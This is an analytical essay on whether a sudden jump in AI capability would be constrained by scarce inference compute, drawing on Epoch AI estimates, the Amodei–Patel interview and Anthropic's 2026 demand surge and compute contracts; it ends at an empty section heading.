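# Would a sudden jump in AI capability outrun the computing capacity available to run it?

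## Why might a much better AI model find too few chips to run on?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their AI models on specialized chips in large data centers. They have to arrange for the chips, buildings and electricity well before they know how much people will want to use the models. A wrong guess usually means some idle machines or annoyed customers. But models don't improve smoothly. A company could finish training a model that does far more useful work than any before it while its contracts were still sized for the weaker predecessor, and the new model would then be scarce for a while. The severity and length of the shortage matter to people who study the risks of advanced AI, because a million copies of a system can do things that a thousand copies can't.

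As a list of premises, the argument for such a scarcity goes like this:

1. Developers buy or rent their inference fleets (the chips, power and buildings they use to run models) in advance, on forecasts of demand.
2. A capability jump, meaning a gain clearly larger than the recent trend predicted, raises demand above the forecast.
3. Developers cannot free existing chips from other uses fast enough to close the gap.
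4. New chips and data centers take many months to arrive.
5. So the new model at first runs in fewer copies than its usefulness would justify.

The capacity lag is the time from the jump until the fleet can meet the demand that the jump created.

Forecasts of demand are sometimes wrong. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that several leading AI companies feared they had bought too little computing power, in some cases because they had not foreseen the surge in demand. Anthropic called demand "difficult to predict" when it announced the launch of its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

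A shortage here means that the chips can't run as many copies of the new model as customers would want. The model could still do more total work in its first week than the old one ever did. Who goes without depends on how the developer limits use. It can raise the price until demand matches the available computing capacity, or hold the price and impose rate limits, which cap how much each customer may use. Lennart Heim, who formerly led research on computing power at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, said in an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that companies so far seem to prefer rate limits, though he expects higher prices to limit demand eventually.

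### What a running copy uses up

Developers need chips both to train a model and to run it. In training, tens of thousands of processors work for weeks or months to set the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model, called inference, takes computing power every time someone uses it. An ordinary software company can add a heavy user at almost no cost, but Heim pointed out that when ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, they need close to 100 times the computing power.

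Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A copy is one running instance of a model working on its own task. In practice, many copies share a group of chips, and how many can run depends on how they share the chips.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, works through the example of running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The weights fill about 500 gigabytes of the rack's memory and are shared by all the copies of the model running on it. Each copy also needs its own store of intermediate results for the text it has read so far, which takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,500 tokens. To write one more token, the chips have to move the weights and every copy's store from memory into the processors, and then do the calculations.

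Moving data and calculating can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the pace. For B copies that each read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000, Epoch's idealized figure for the time needed is

t = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds.

The 869 comes from moving the weights, and it is the same for one copy as for hundreds. A rack running only a few copies is therefore far from full, and a rack with 435 copies takes only about a quarter longer than a rack with one. But past roughly 870 copies, the calculations become the bottleneck, so total output stops rising and each added copy slows down all the others.

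Long inputs lower the ceiling. With 25,000 tokens of input, the turning point falls from 870 copies to 130. Epoch estimated that all the Nvidia chips of this generation sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 with short inputs, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Long inputs are typical of AI agents, which work for hours with large amounts of code or documents in their input, and people who worry about large numbers of AI copies mostly have agents in mind.

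### Why a better model may cost more to run

One reason is that the better model may be bigger. Running a model with more weights requires moving more data and doing more calculation for every token, so each copy takes a larger share of the available chips.

The other reason is that a model can give better answers by writing more tokens first, which uses more computing power. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates, as a rule of thumb, that a tenfold increase in the computing power spent on inference improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training, the main phase of training. By that rule, matching a tenfold larger pre-training run through longer thinking alone takes about 27 times the inference. According to the same essay, a developer that uses a hundred times as much inference per task can run the new model on only 1% as many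 tasks at once as if the same gain had come from pre-training. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* draws the same conclusion.

A recent jump in capability came with a model that needed a lot of computing power or money to produce a given amount of output. In March 2026, a draft announcement leaked from Anthropic about a model named Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that it was larger and more expensive than the company's previous top models. In the draft, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos*, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promised to make it much more efficient before any general release.

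The promise seems to have held up, judging by prices. Anthropic charged the selected organizations that got Mythos Preview $125 per million tokens of output. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June as a model of the same class, cost $50, and the current version costs $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Prices include a profit margin, so they are only a rough guide to serving costs. In May, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) quoted a remark by the analyst Anton Leicht that a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year, but the frontier keeps getting more expensive. That described the arrival of Mythos well, but not the following months, when the frontier moved up and its price came down.

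Cheaper serving shortens the capacity lag, just as a larger fleet does. If a jump in capability multiplies demand by J overnight and demand then stays level, a fleet that grows by a factor of g each year catches up after ln J / ln g years. Epoch put the growth of the world's inference capacity at 3.4-fold a year, so a tripling of demand would take about eleven months to absorb. With the 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026, it would take a little under nine. If the developer also cut serving cost by a factor of 2.5, the size of the price drop from Mythos Preview to Fable 5, the original eleven months would shrink to less than two.

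Demand probably wouldn't stay where it is, though. Epoch's rough indicators suggested that token use was growing about tenfold a year even without a sudden jump in capability, although Epoch could not tell how much of this came from small, cheap models. If demand keeps growing faster than the fleet of chips, building at the usual pace will never close the gap, and the developer will have to serve the model more efficiently, take chips from other uses, or raise prices.

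### Why the number of copies matters

Forethought's essay calls the number of copies a key parameter because it affects how much a new model changes the world on the day it is ready. Copies can be treated as labor. In Epoch AI's model of the economics, output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is the computing power used to run the AI model, T is the computing power used to train it, and c is a constant around 1. Twice as many copies of a given model therefore do twice the work. Under this formula, a chip shortage doesn't cancel a jump in capability, because a better-trained model still produces more on the same chips.

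How much AI workers could speed up AI research depends partly on how their numbers compare with those of human researchers. *Counting AGIs* observes that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI. If developers can put at least that many human-level AI workers on the same research, progress should speed up substantially, and the improved systems could then speed it up further. The effect of a few hundred such workers would be much harder to notice.

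If the first AI systems able to do a skilled job cost much less than the people who do it now, their developer can rent them out and spend the profit on chips to run more copies. If they cost more than human wages, the developer can't fund more copies this way, and Forethought's essay suggests that researchers could then have time to study such systems before they have large effects on society.

The number of copies is a limited measure of danger. A hundred thousand copies of a mediocre model do not equal one brilliant model, and coordinating them may take a lot of effort, as it does in human organizations. Identical copies may also share blind spots. But a single copy could do harm through one well-chosen act if it were capable enough. The labor argument is about work that needs many workers, such as research, running businesses, or attacking many targets at once.

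### Compute overhang

The opposing idea, a hardware overhang, is older than the current generation of models. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Once one such system exists, a great many probably do. The page also describes the alternative, in which the software is developed while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful AI stays rare for some time.

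The usual reason to expect an overhang is that training a model takes an enormous cluster of chips, while running one copy takes only a small share of the capacity of a few chips. Whoever has trained a model therefore already has the hardware to run very many copies at once. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), devrandom estimates about a million. This argument challenges premise 3, because the chips already exist, the developer controls them, and they are free once training ends.

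Making models bigger does not weaken this reasoning. As a commenter on devrandom's post noted, a model with ten times as many weights, trained on the same data, needs ten times as much computing both to train and to run, so the ratio of training to running compute stays the same. Since developers tend to use more data for bigger models, the ratio may even grow. Longer thinking at run time weakens the reasoning, because each copy then needs more computing without requiring a larger training cluster. The reasoning also depends on the cluster being free once training ends, and the developer may well want it for the next model.

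According to *Taboo "compute overhang"*, researchers use the term "compute overhang" in several incompatible senses. In one common sense, set out in *Computing Overhang*, an overhang appears when a new algorithm uses existing hardware so much more efficiently that a powerful AI suddenly needs only a small fraction of the available machines. A jump of that kind would lower the serving cost while raising capability, leaving little support for premise 5.

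It may be more useful to think of overhang and shortage as two ends of one scale. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of AI that speeds up its own development, defines "physical headroom" as the computing capacity that infrastructure can support when the software reaches human level, divided by the capacity that human-level AI requires. With a headroom of 8, infrastructure stays ahead of the software until superintelligence. With 2, capacity runs short before then and slows the transition, and with 0.75 the shortage delays even the human-level system. These values are illustrative, and the model covers whether a given capability can run at all, not how many copies can run. But the requirement grows exponentially in the model, so ample headroom at one level of capability can disappear at a slightly higher one.

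### Whose chips?

"Enough hardware" can mean the computing capacity the developer holds, the capacity that exists worldwide, or the capacity manufacturers could build. People on both sides of the argument switch between these meanings, even though the amounts are very different.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best figures on developers' computing capacity, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could use about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, with wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference that year, so unless it moved chips from research, a new model would at first have had to share the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s with every older model still in service.

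Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that around 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of them. OpenAI used 10% to 15%. A company with a suddenly very valuable model could try to outbid the other users, a possibility that premise 3 has to rule out. But even if OpenAI had rented every AI chip on Earth, its capacity would have grown seven- to tenfold, well short of the hundredfold surge that Heim used as his example of demand nobody could serve.

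Manufacturers' output depends on a long chain of suppliers, each with its own reasons for caution. Heim gave the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, which cannot afford to build factories that might stand partly empty. Memory chips are also in short supply. According to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, all three big producers had sold most of their 2026 supply by April.

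Newman argues that an overhang used to exist at this level too. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and they could switch to AI chips fairly easily. That slack has helped the world's AI computing capacity grow a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. It is now running out, as AI takes up a growing share of all advanced chips and memory.

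The spare capacity in other companies' data centers could also disappear. In an illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples. Within five years they use about 80% of the total. A developer in that position would have few chips left to rent from others, so after a jump in capability it would have to wait for new ones.

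## How do AI companies decide how much capacity to buy before they know the demand?

The fullest public explanation is probably the one Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei had a hunch that within a year or two AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a great many copies of a system as capable as a Nobel Prize winner. Patel asked why, given that belief, Anthropic was buying less computing power than some of its competitors.

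### The cost of being a year off

Amodei said that building or reserving a data center takes a year or two, so in early 2026 he was choosing Anthropic's capacity for 2027. Anthropic's revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. If it kept growing about tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To serve that much demand, he could order $1 trillion a year of computing power starting in late 2027, but he would have to commit to about five years of it, or $5 trillion in total.

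He said nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if revenue then reached only $800 billion, and that it would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold or if the tenfold growth came a year late. He therefore bought enough computing capacity for what he called "pretty strong upside worlds", but not enough for another year of tenfold growth, and accepted some risk that customers would want more than Anthropic could serve.

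Amodei was fairly confident about the technology but much less sure how soon the revenue would follow. Trillions of dollars might arrive one or two years after the "country of geniuses", or conceivably five, though he doubted it would take that long. An AI system might invent a cure quickly, but people would still have to test it, get it approved and manufacture it. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which a developer can set up very easily, reaches large companies many months later than startups, because lawyers, security staff and several layers of managers have to agree first.

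The capacity argument assumes the jump in capability comes as a surprise. On Amodei's account, a developer could foresee the jump and still run short of capacity, because it wouldn't risk the company on customers paying on schedule. But slow adoption also eases the shortage by giving builders time to catch up.

### Patel's objection

Patel thought Amodei's caution about buying computing power didn't fit his forecast. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run a real country of geniuses. If banks and drug companies didn't want to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on making AI better. He considered the market large enough because the world pays around $50 trillion a year in wages. Even on the slowest timeline Amodei gave, Patel argued, Anthropic should want about $10 trillion of computing power by 2029.

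Amodei replied that nobody could manufacture that much by mid-2027, and that a company that ordered it would go bankrupt if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead. He also doubted that $1 trillion a year would buy much more progress than $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was spending the trillion.

Amodei and Patel came closest to agreeing on the industry as a whole. Amodei guessed that AI companies and their suppliers were building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 (data centers are usually measured by the electricity they draw) and that the figure was tripling every year. That would give about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, this capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, which is the scale Patel had in mind. But Patel pointed out that this was the total for the whole industry. He guessed 10 gigawatts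 for Anthropic in 2027 or 2028, and Amodei said only that this was too small.

Patel is right that a developer can use AI researchers without waiting for any customer, and this is the best reason to buy more capacity than sales would justify. But the developer has to pay its cloud provider every month, and better research brings in money only after it has produced a model that people buy.

### How training absorbs forecasting errors

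Amodei gave Patel a simplified model of an AI company, with numbers he said were not exact. The company first decides to spend $100 billion a year on computing power. It plans to use half for training and half for inference, and the $50 billion of inference supports $150 billion of revenue. If demand exactly matches the forecast, the company makes a $50 billion profit.

By then the total is fixed, but the company can still shift computing power between inference and research. In this model, if the company has overestimated demand and customers want only $30 billion worth of inference, revenue is $90 billion, the company loses $10 billion, and its researchers get $70 billion of computing power instead of $50 billion. If it has underestimated demand and customers want $70 billion worth, research shrinks to $30 billion and profit grows to $110 billion.

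Amodei argued for half because a company that trained nothing would fall behind and lose its customers, while extra training brings diminishing returns. Raising research from 50% to 70% of the total makes it only 1.4 times as large, which brings a small improvement. Epoch AI's older analysis, *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, reached a similar split from the fact that developers can often trade one for the other, for instance by training a smaller model for longer so that it needs less compute to run. If ten times the training lets a model do the same work with a tenth of the inference, a developer using 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could use 10 for each and get the same result with 20 units instead of 101.

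If increasing training compute by β orders of magnitude reduces inference compute by α orders of magnitude, total compute is lowest when training gets a share α/(α + β) of it. That share is far from a half only if α and β are very different. The calculation assumes that developers know future demand, which Epoch admits is false.

In Amodei's model, the half of computing capacity meant for training is also a reserve for serving customers. Demand could reach twice the forecast before that reserve ran out, so a fleet that looks fully used may still have considerable room for more demand. How quickly a developer could switch chips from training to serving customers, and how much research it would give up, are separate questions.

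### The newsvendor rule

Economists have a textbook rule for buying under uncertain demand, called the newsvendor rule after a newspaper seller who has to decide in the morning how many papers to buy and can't sell the leftovers the next day. Applying it to Amodei's numbers is only an illustration, because he didn't mention the rule and his numbers are stylized. The illustration assumes that the company won't divert the half of its computing capacity used for training, so it has to meet customers' demand from the half used for inference.

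Each dollar of inference capacity costs $1 and earns $3 if there is demand for it. A missing dollar of capacity therefore loses the company $2 of profit, and a surplus dollar wastes $1. Let F(Q) be the probability that demand turns out no larger than the capacity Q. The company should keep adding capacity until the expected gain from one more dollar equals the expected waste:

2 × (1 − F(Q)) = 1 × F(Q), which gives F(Q) = 2/(2 + 1) = 67%.

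The best purchase covers demand in 67% of cases. In the remaining third, the company runs short even though it made no mistake. If surplus chips recover half their cost by doing useful research, each surplus dollar wastes only 50 cents, and the best purchase then covers demand in 2/(2 + 0.5) = 80% of cases.

A company may also be able to rent chips at the last minute for a higher price. If late rentals are cheap enough, it makes sense to order less in advance. For example, if they cost twice the advance price, each dollar of capacity the company is short costs only $1 extra, and the best advance purchase meets demand in just 1/(1 + 1) = 50% of cases.

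The risk of bankruptcy also lowers the figure. The newspaper seller will be back tomorrow whatever happens today, so every unsold paper costs him the same. A company that has committed to far too much capacity can go bankrupt and lose all its future profits, so the surplus dollars that might bankrupt it cost much more than $1 each. If this risk raised the average cost of a surplus dollar to $3, the best purchase would cover only 2/(2 + 3) = 40% of cases, and the company would expect to run short in the other 60%.

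To turn these percentages into quantities, suppose the company's forecast for demand growth is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a midpoint of fivefold growth and a one-in-six chance of tenfold growth or more.

| Assumption | Loss per missing dollar | Loss per surplus dollar | Share of cases covered | Capacity to have, as a multiple of today's demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus chips are useless | $2 | $1 | 67% | 6.7 |
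| Surplus chips recover half their cost | $2 | $0.50 | 80% | 9.0 |
| Late rentals cost double | $1 | $1 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Surplus may cause bankruptcy | $2 | $3 | 40% | 4.2 |

Patel and Amodei disagreed mostly about how much a company would lose by buying too much or too little capacity. Patel thought surplus chips would do very valuable research, so almost none of the money spent on them would be wasted. He also thought a company short of chips would lose more than the immediate sales if a rival pulled ahead in the meantime. Either belief is a reason to buy more capacity. Amodei expected diminishing returns and feared bankruptcy, which are reasons to buy less.

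In his simplified model, a company spends two thirds of its expected revenue on computing power, so it breaks even if demand is two thirds of what it planned for and still makes money if revenue falls 20% short. A company that ordered for tenfold growth and got fivefold would have $75 billion in revenue against a bill of $100 billion, a loss that patient investors might cover. If the growth came a year late, it would have $15 billion in revenue against the same bill, and few investors would cover that loss. The $800 billion example is harsher than the model because there he imagined spending all of his expected revenue on computing power.

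### Only demand above the forecast causes a shortage

AI companies order computing capacity for the demand they expect a year or two later. Their forecasts already include a lot of growth, some of it from better models, so the capacity they have this year was not sized just for last year's model and customers.

The company in the first row of the table has ordered 6.7 times today's capacity. If an unexpectedly capable new model pushes demand to ten times today's level, demand will be about 1.5 times the company's capacity. If demand then stayed flat and the company's fleet grew 3.4-fold a year, Epoch's estimate for the world's inference capacity, the company would close the gap in about four months. A fleet that only matched last year's demand would take almost two years to catch up at that rate.

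Ordered chips add capacity only once they are running. A company that releases a model in March has to run it at first on the chips delivered by then, even if a much larger batch is due in the autumn.

### What Anthropic bought

Amodei had declined to buy capacity for tenfold growth, but growth in early 2026 was roughly 80-fold. According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, demand for Claude Code and for Cowork, a similar tool for office work, surprised the company, and it scrambled to sign new contracts. *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, relayed The Information's count of 14.8 gigawatts contracted from October 2025 onward, on top of the 1 to 2 gigawatts that Anthropic had reserved before. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, used public announcements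 to piece together a similar path, from about 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade.

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show how hard it was to forecast demand. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The growth was very uneven. Revenue grew 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second, a pace that would give about 35-fold growth in a year. It then grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, a pace of less than fivefold a year.

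Some of that slowdown may have been unrelated to the size of the market. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and mentioned claims that summer is a slow season. Revenue also understates demand whenever the company is turning customers away. Still, a manager who had extrapolated from June would have been badly wrong by September, and fivefold growth was one of the cases Amodei had called ruinous for a company that planned on tenfold.

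Anthropic's spending on computing power rose even faster than its revenue over the summer. It increased 77%, from $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to $9.9 billion in the third. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter total went on short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts.

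So about half of the quarter's spending bought computing power that Anthropic had not secured under long contracts. Because short-term chips cost more, they must have made up a smaller share of its chips than of its spending. Still, premise 1 looks too strong if it means that a developer is limited to what it ordered a year or two ago, since Anthropic could get more at short notice by paying more.

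Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing power fell from about $2.10 to $1.70, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the short-term contracts and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. In Amodei's simplified model, a company that underestimates demand becomes more profitable. But the model leaves out late purchases of computing power, which give the owners of spare chips part of the profit from the scarcity.

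### Contracts and their escape clauses

By November 2026 Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. At the third quarter's pace Anthropic was spending about $39 billion a year, so the contracts already signed would raise its bill about 1.8-fold over the next year. That is the minimum increase, and newer chips do more work per dollar, but it is still modest for a company whose revenue had just grown twelvefold.

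Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion as they deliver computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. But about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign fixed multi-year deals, which would make demand easier to predict.

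Anthropic also puts off part of the decision through Anthropic Direct, its program of leasing chips in dedicated data centers. It secures the sites and power early but orders chips only once it has a clearer idea of what it needs. Some of the power commitments run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic still has to forecast demand, since chips are useless without a powered building, but it can make its most expensive choice, ordering the chips, with more recent information.

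Other contracts let one or both parties leave early. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029 from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, but Cape Fear Advisors noted that either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice from early 2027. This helps a buyer who fears overcommitting, but it also means SpaceX could take the chips back during a shortage.

In the early November version of the filing, about $213.8 billion of the commitments depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or came with a right to cancel. According to the analyst Nick Patience, for example, Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline for its lease, and up to $44.6 billion with another cloud company, Nscale, depends on financing that no one has yet provided. A developer that forecasts demand correctly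 can therefore still lack capacity if a supplier fails to deliver.

Anthropic looks further from bankruptcy than it did in February. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand when the company filed, more than its contracts require over the next year, and Patience put the proceeds of the November share sale at about $81 billion. Suppliers have also taken on some of the risk. In two financing deals that Epoch AI examined, Google and Broadcom, which designs chips with Google, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic or its data center partner stopped paying. With this much protection, one bad year probably wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic, and under the newsvendor rule it should buy more capacity. But it will need a lot of new revenue to pay its bills through 2030.

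### The companies that committed to more

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reported Amodei's view that some companies were taking on too much risk. He later told Patel he had the impression that some of them had "not written down the spreadsheet". He did not name them, and he added that Anthropic's own purchases were comparable to those of the biggest players.

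In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to spend $50 billion on American data centers, a figure that *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) contrasted with the budgets of the large cloud companies. OpenAI began 2026 with about 40% more computing power than Anthropic, by Epoch's estimates. In September, *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) compared OpenAI's $750 billion of commitments with Anthropic's $517 billion. Two months later, Anthropic's filing showed $900.9 billion. The totals don't count the same things, since Anthropic's includes leases and contracts that run to 2045, but it would be hard to keep calling Anthropic the more cautious company.

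In February those companies planned to invest far more in 2026 alone: $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet, Google's parent, and up to $135 billion at Meta. Fortune reported that by October the plans had grown to about $220 billion at Amazon, $205 billion at Alphabet and $145 billion at Meta, with another $170 billion at Microsoft.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google can take more risk because they rent computing power to thousands of businesses, so a chip that one AI developer doesn't need can go to another customer. They also have large profits from older businesses to carry them through a bad year. Under the newsvendor rule, since each dollar of surplus capacity costs them less, they should buy enough to meet demand in a larger share of the possible outcomes.

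When cloud companies build more capacity than they need, AI developers can rent the spare chips at short notice. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI, and Anthropic warned investors that these companies might put their own needs first. A jump in capability that surprised the whole industry would leave them all short of chips at once, so spare chips would be hardest to rent when developers needed them most.

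Customers may be seeing the effects of the difference in buying strategy. In a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience published, 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Anthropic's early caution could explain that order, but so could heavier use per customer. A company can also set plan allowances for pricing reasons, even when it has spare chips.

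## What happened in 2026 when demand outran capacity?

Anthropic's customers ran into usage limits at several points in 2026, and Amodei publicly discussed the reasons more than once. The year's launches are therefore the best available test of premise 2, that a capability jump raises demand above the forecast. Ideally, there would be figures for how much better each new model was, how fast demand rose, how tightly the company limited access, and how long the limits took to ease. No launch has all four, so this section uses interviews, launch notices and news reports to fill the gaps.

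### Eightyfold growth

At a developer conference on May 6, Amodei said Anthropic had tried "to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year" but had seen 80-fold growth. VentureBeat reported that he blamed this for the company's "difficulties with compute".

The 80-fold figure is an annual rate calculated from a single quarter. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, Amodei explained that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, and that tripling four times gives about 80. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the rate correctly in the article itself, but its title overstates the quarter's growth more than twentyfold.

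Anthropic's annualized revenue (the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. OpenAI has argued that the $30 billion is about $8 billion too high because Anthropic includes Amazon's and Google's share of sales made through their clouds. If Anthropic counted the same way throughout, this affects the level of revenue more than its growth.

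Comparing 80 with 10 makes the forecast look wrong by a factor of eight. But the plan has to be converted to a quarterly rate too. Tenfold growth in a year is 10^(1/4), or about 1.8-fold growth in a quarter, so at the end of March demand was

3 / 1.8 ≈ 1.7

times what Anthropic had planned for. This assumes that the plan rose at a steady rate and that the need for computing power rose in line with revenue. A shortfall of that size is enough to make a service slow and unreliable at busy times, but it is a long way from eightfold.

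The plan may also have allowed for less growth than Amodei suggested. In February he had told Patel that he wasn't buying enough capacity for another year of tenfold growth. Those remarks don't strictly contradict his account of the plan, because they were about capacity for 2027, and Anthropic would have ordered its capacity for early 2026 well before then. But by June he was answering critics, and he told Chang that he didn't think Anthropic had bought too little "by any reasonable standard". If Anthropic had actually planned for fivefold growth, demand at the end of March was about twice what it had planned for.

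Amodei also said it would have been irrational to plan for 80-fold growth, because a company that did so and grew only tenfold would have eight times the capacity it needed. The pace could not have lasted either. Growing 80-fold from $9 billion would have brought annual revenue to $720 billion by the end of the year, and he pointed out that no company on Earth has revenue on that scale.

He also told Chang that Anthropic might have three or four times as much computing power in a year, though he declined to give exact numbers. That is harder to reconcile with a tenfold plan. To serve ten times the demand, the company would have to get about 2.5 to 3.3 times as much revenue from each unit of computing power, by running models more efficiently, charging more, or moving chips over from research. That may have been the plan, but it would have depended on both engineering progress and chip deliveries,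 and could have failed if either fell short.

### New models or new products?

Premise 2 is about demand that follows a jump in capability, and early 2026 had no obvious jump. Anthropic released improved models in quick succession, and its best generally available model went from Claude Opus 4.7 in early May to Opus 4.8 by early June. The much stronger Mythos Preview came out in April, but only about 50 organizations could use it. So nearly all of the growth from $9 billion to $30 billion came from models that were ordinary improvements on their predecessors.

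Claude Code, which Anthropic launched in mid-2025, probably accounted for no more than about a third of the $5 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic added between the end of December and February, although VentureBeat credited the growth largely to it. By VentureBeat's own figures, Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $1 billion within six months of its launch and reached a little over $2.5 billion by February, about 18% of Anthropic's total. Programming as a whole must have contributed a larger share, because many other customers build Claude into their own software, including programming tools that compete with Claude Code.

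Claude Code increased how much computing power each customer used. A chatbot answers a question and stops, while Claude Code reads a program's files, plans a series of changes, carries them out, checks the results and tries again. The average developer who uses it does so for 20 hours a week. Weekly users doubled between January 1 and February, and business subscriptions quadrupled. Anthropic's engineers now have Claude Code write most of their code, which uses computing power without bringing in revenue.

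But an agent is worth running for 20 hours a week only if its model rarely gets stuck, so the product alone doesn't explain the demand either. Lisa Crofoot, who leads product work on research at Anthropic, said in May that Claude could barely format a spreadsheet table without errors less than a year earlier, but now did the work of a senior financial analyst. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time*, reported her remark along with one from Lori Beer, JPMorgan's chief information officer, who thought the technology was already ahead of what companies could "digest and absorb".

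If Beer is right, demand in any month partly reflects improvements from several months earlier that customers are only then learning to use. That makes it very hard to tell how much of the surge came from models and how much from products, and nobody seems to have published a convincing attempt. Most likely, gradual improvement made agents reliable enough for everyday programming at about the time a convenient product for running them became available. Demand can evidently triple in a quarter without a capability jump, so a shortage soon after a launch doesn't prove that the launch caused it.

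### Peak hours and software bugs

Anthropic responded to the shortage by tightening rate limits, and tightened them further at peak hours for subscribers to Pro and Max, its paid plans for individuals. Limits at peak hours make sense because a company needs enough computing capacity for the busiest part of the day and has some to spare the rest of the time, so running a job that a customer puts off until the evening costs it almost nothing. In April, Anthropic acknowledged "inevitable strain on our infrastructure" that had hurt reliability and performance, especially at peak hours.

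The chip shortage didn't cause all of the complaints. Anthropic admitted in late April that three software bugs had been making Claude Code worse since March 4. Users had reported the problem in early March, but the company couldn't reproduce it. Quiroz-Gutierrez found customers on social media who said they were cancelling because of poor performance. They couldn't tell whether a bug or the shortage was the cause, so the number of angry posts is a poor measure of the shortage.

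On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center. It doubled paying customers' five-hour limits on Claude Code and ended the peak-hour reductions for Pro and Max. This came about five weeks after the end of the quarter in which demand had tripled, which fits Amodei's remark to Chang that a company with enough demand will get its computing power, though it "might just take a month or two". Most of the capacity in Anthropic's larger deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia wasn't due until late 2026 or early 2027, so the company still had to worry about the next launch.

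### The launch of Claude Fable 5

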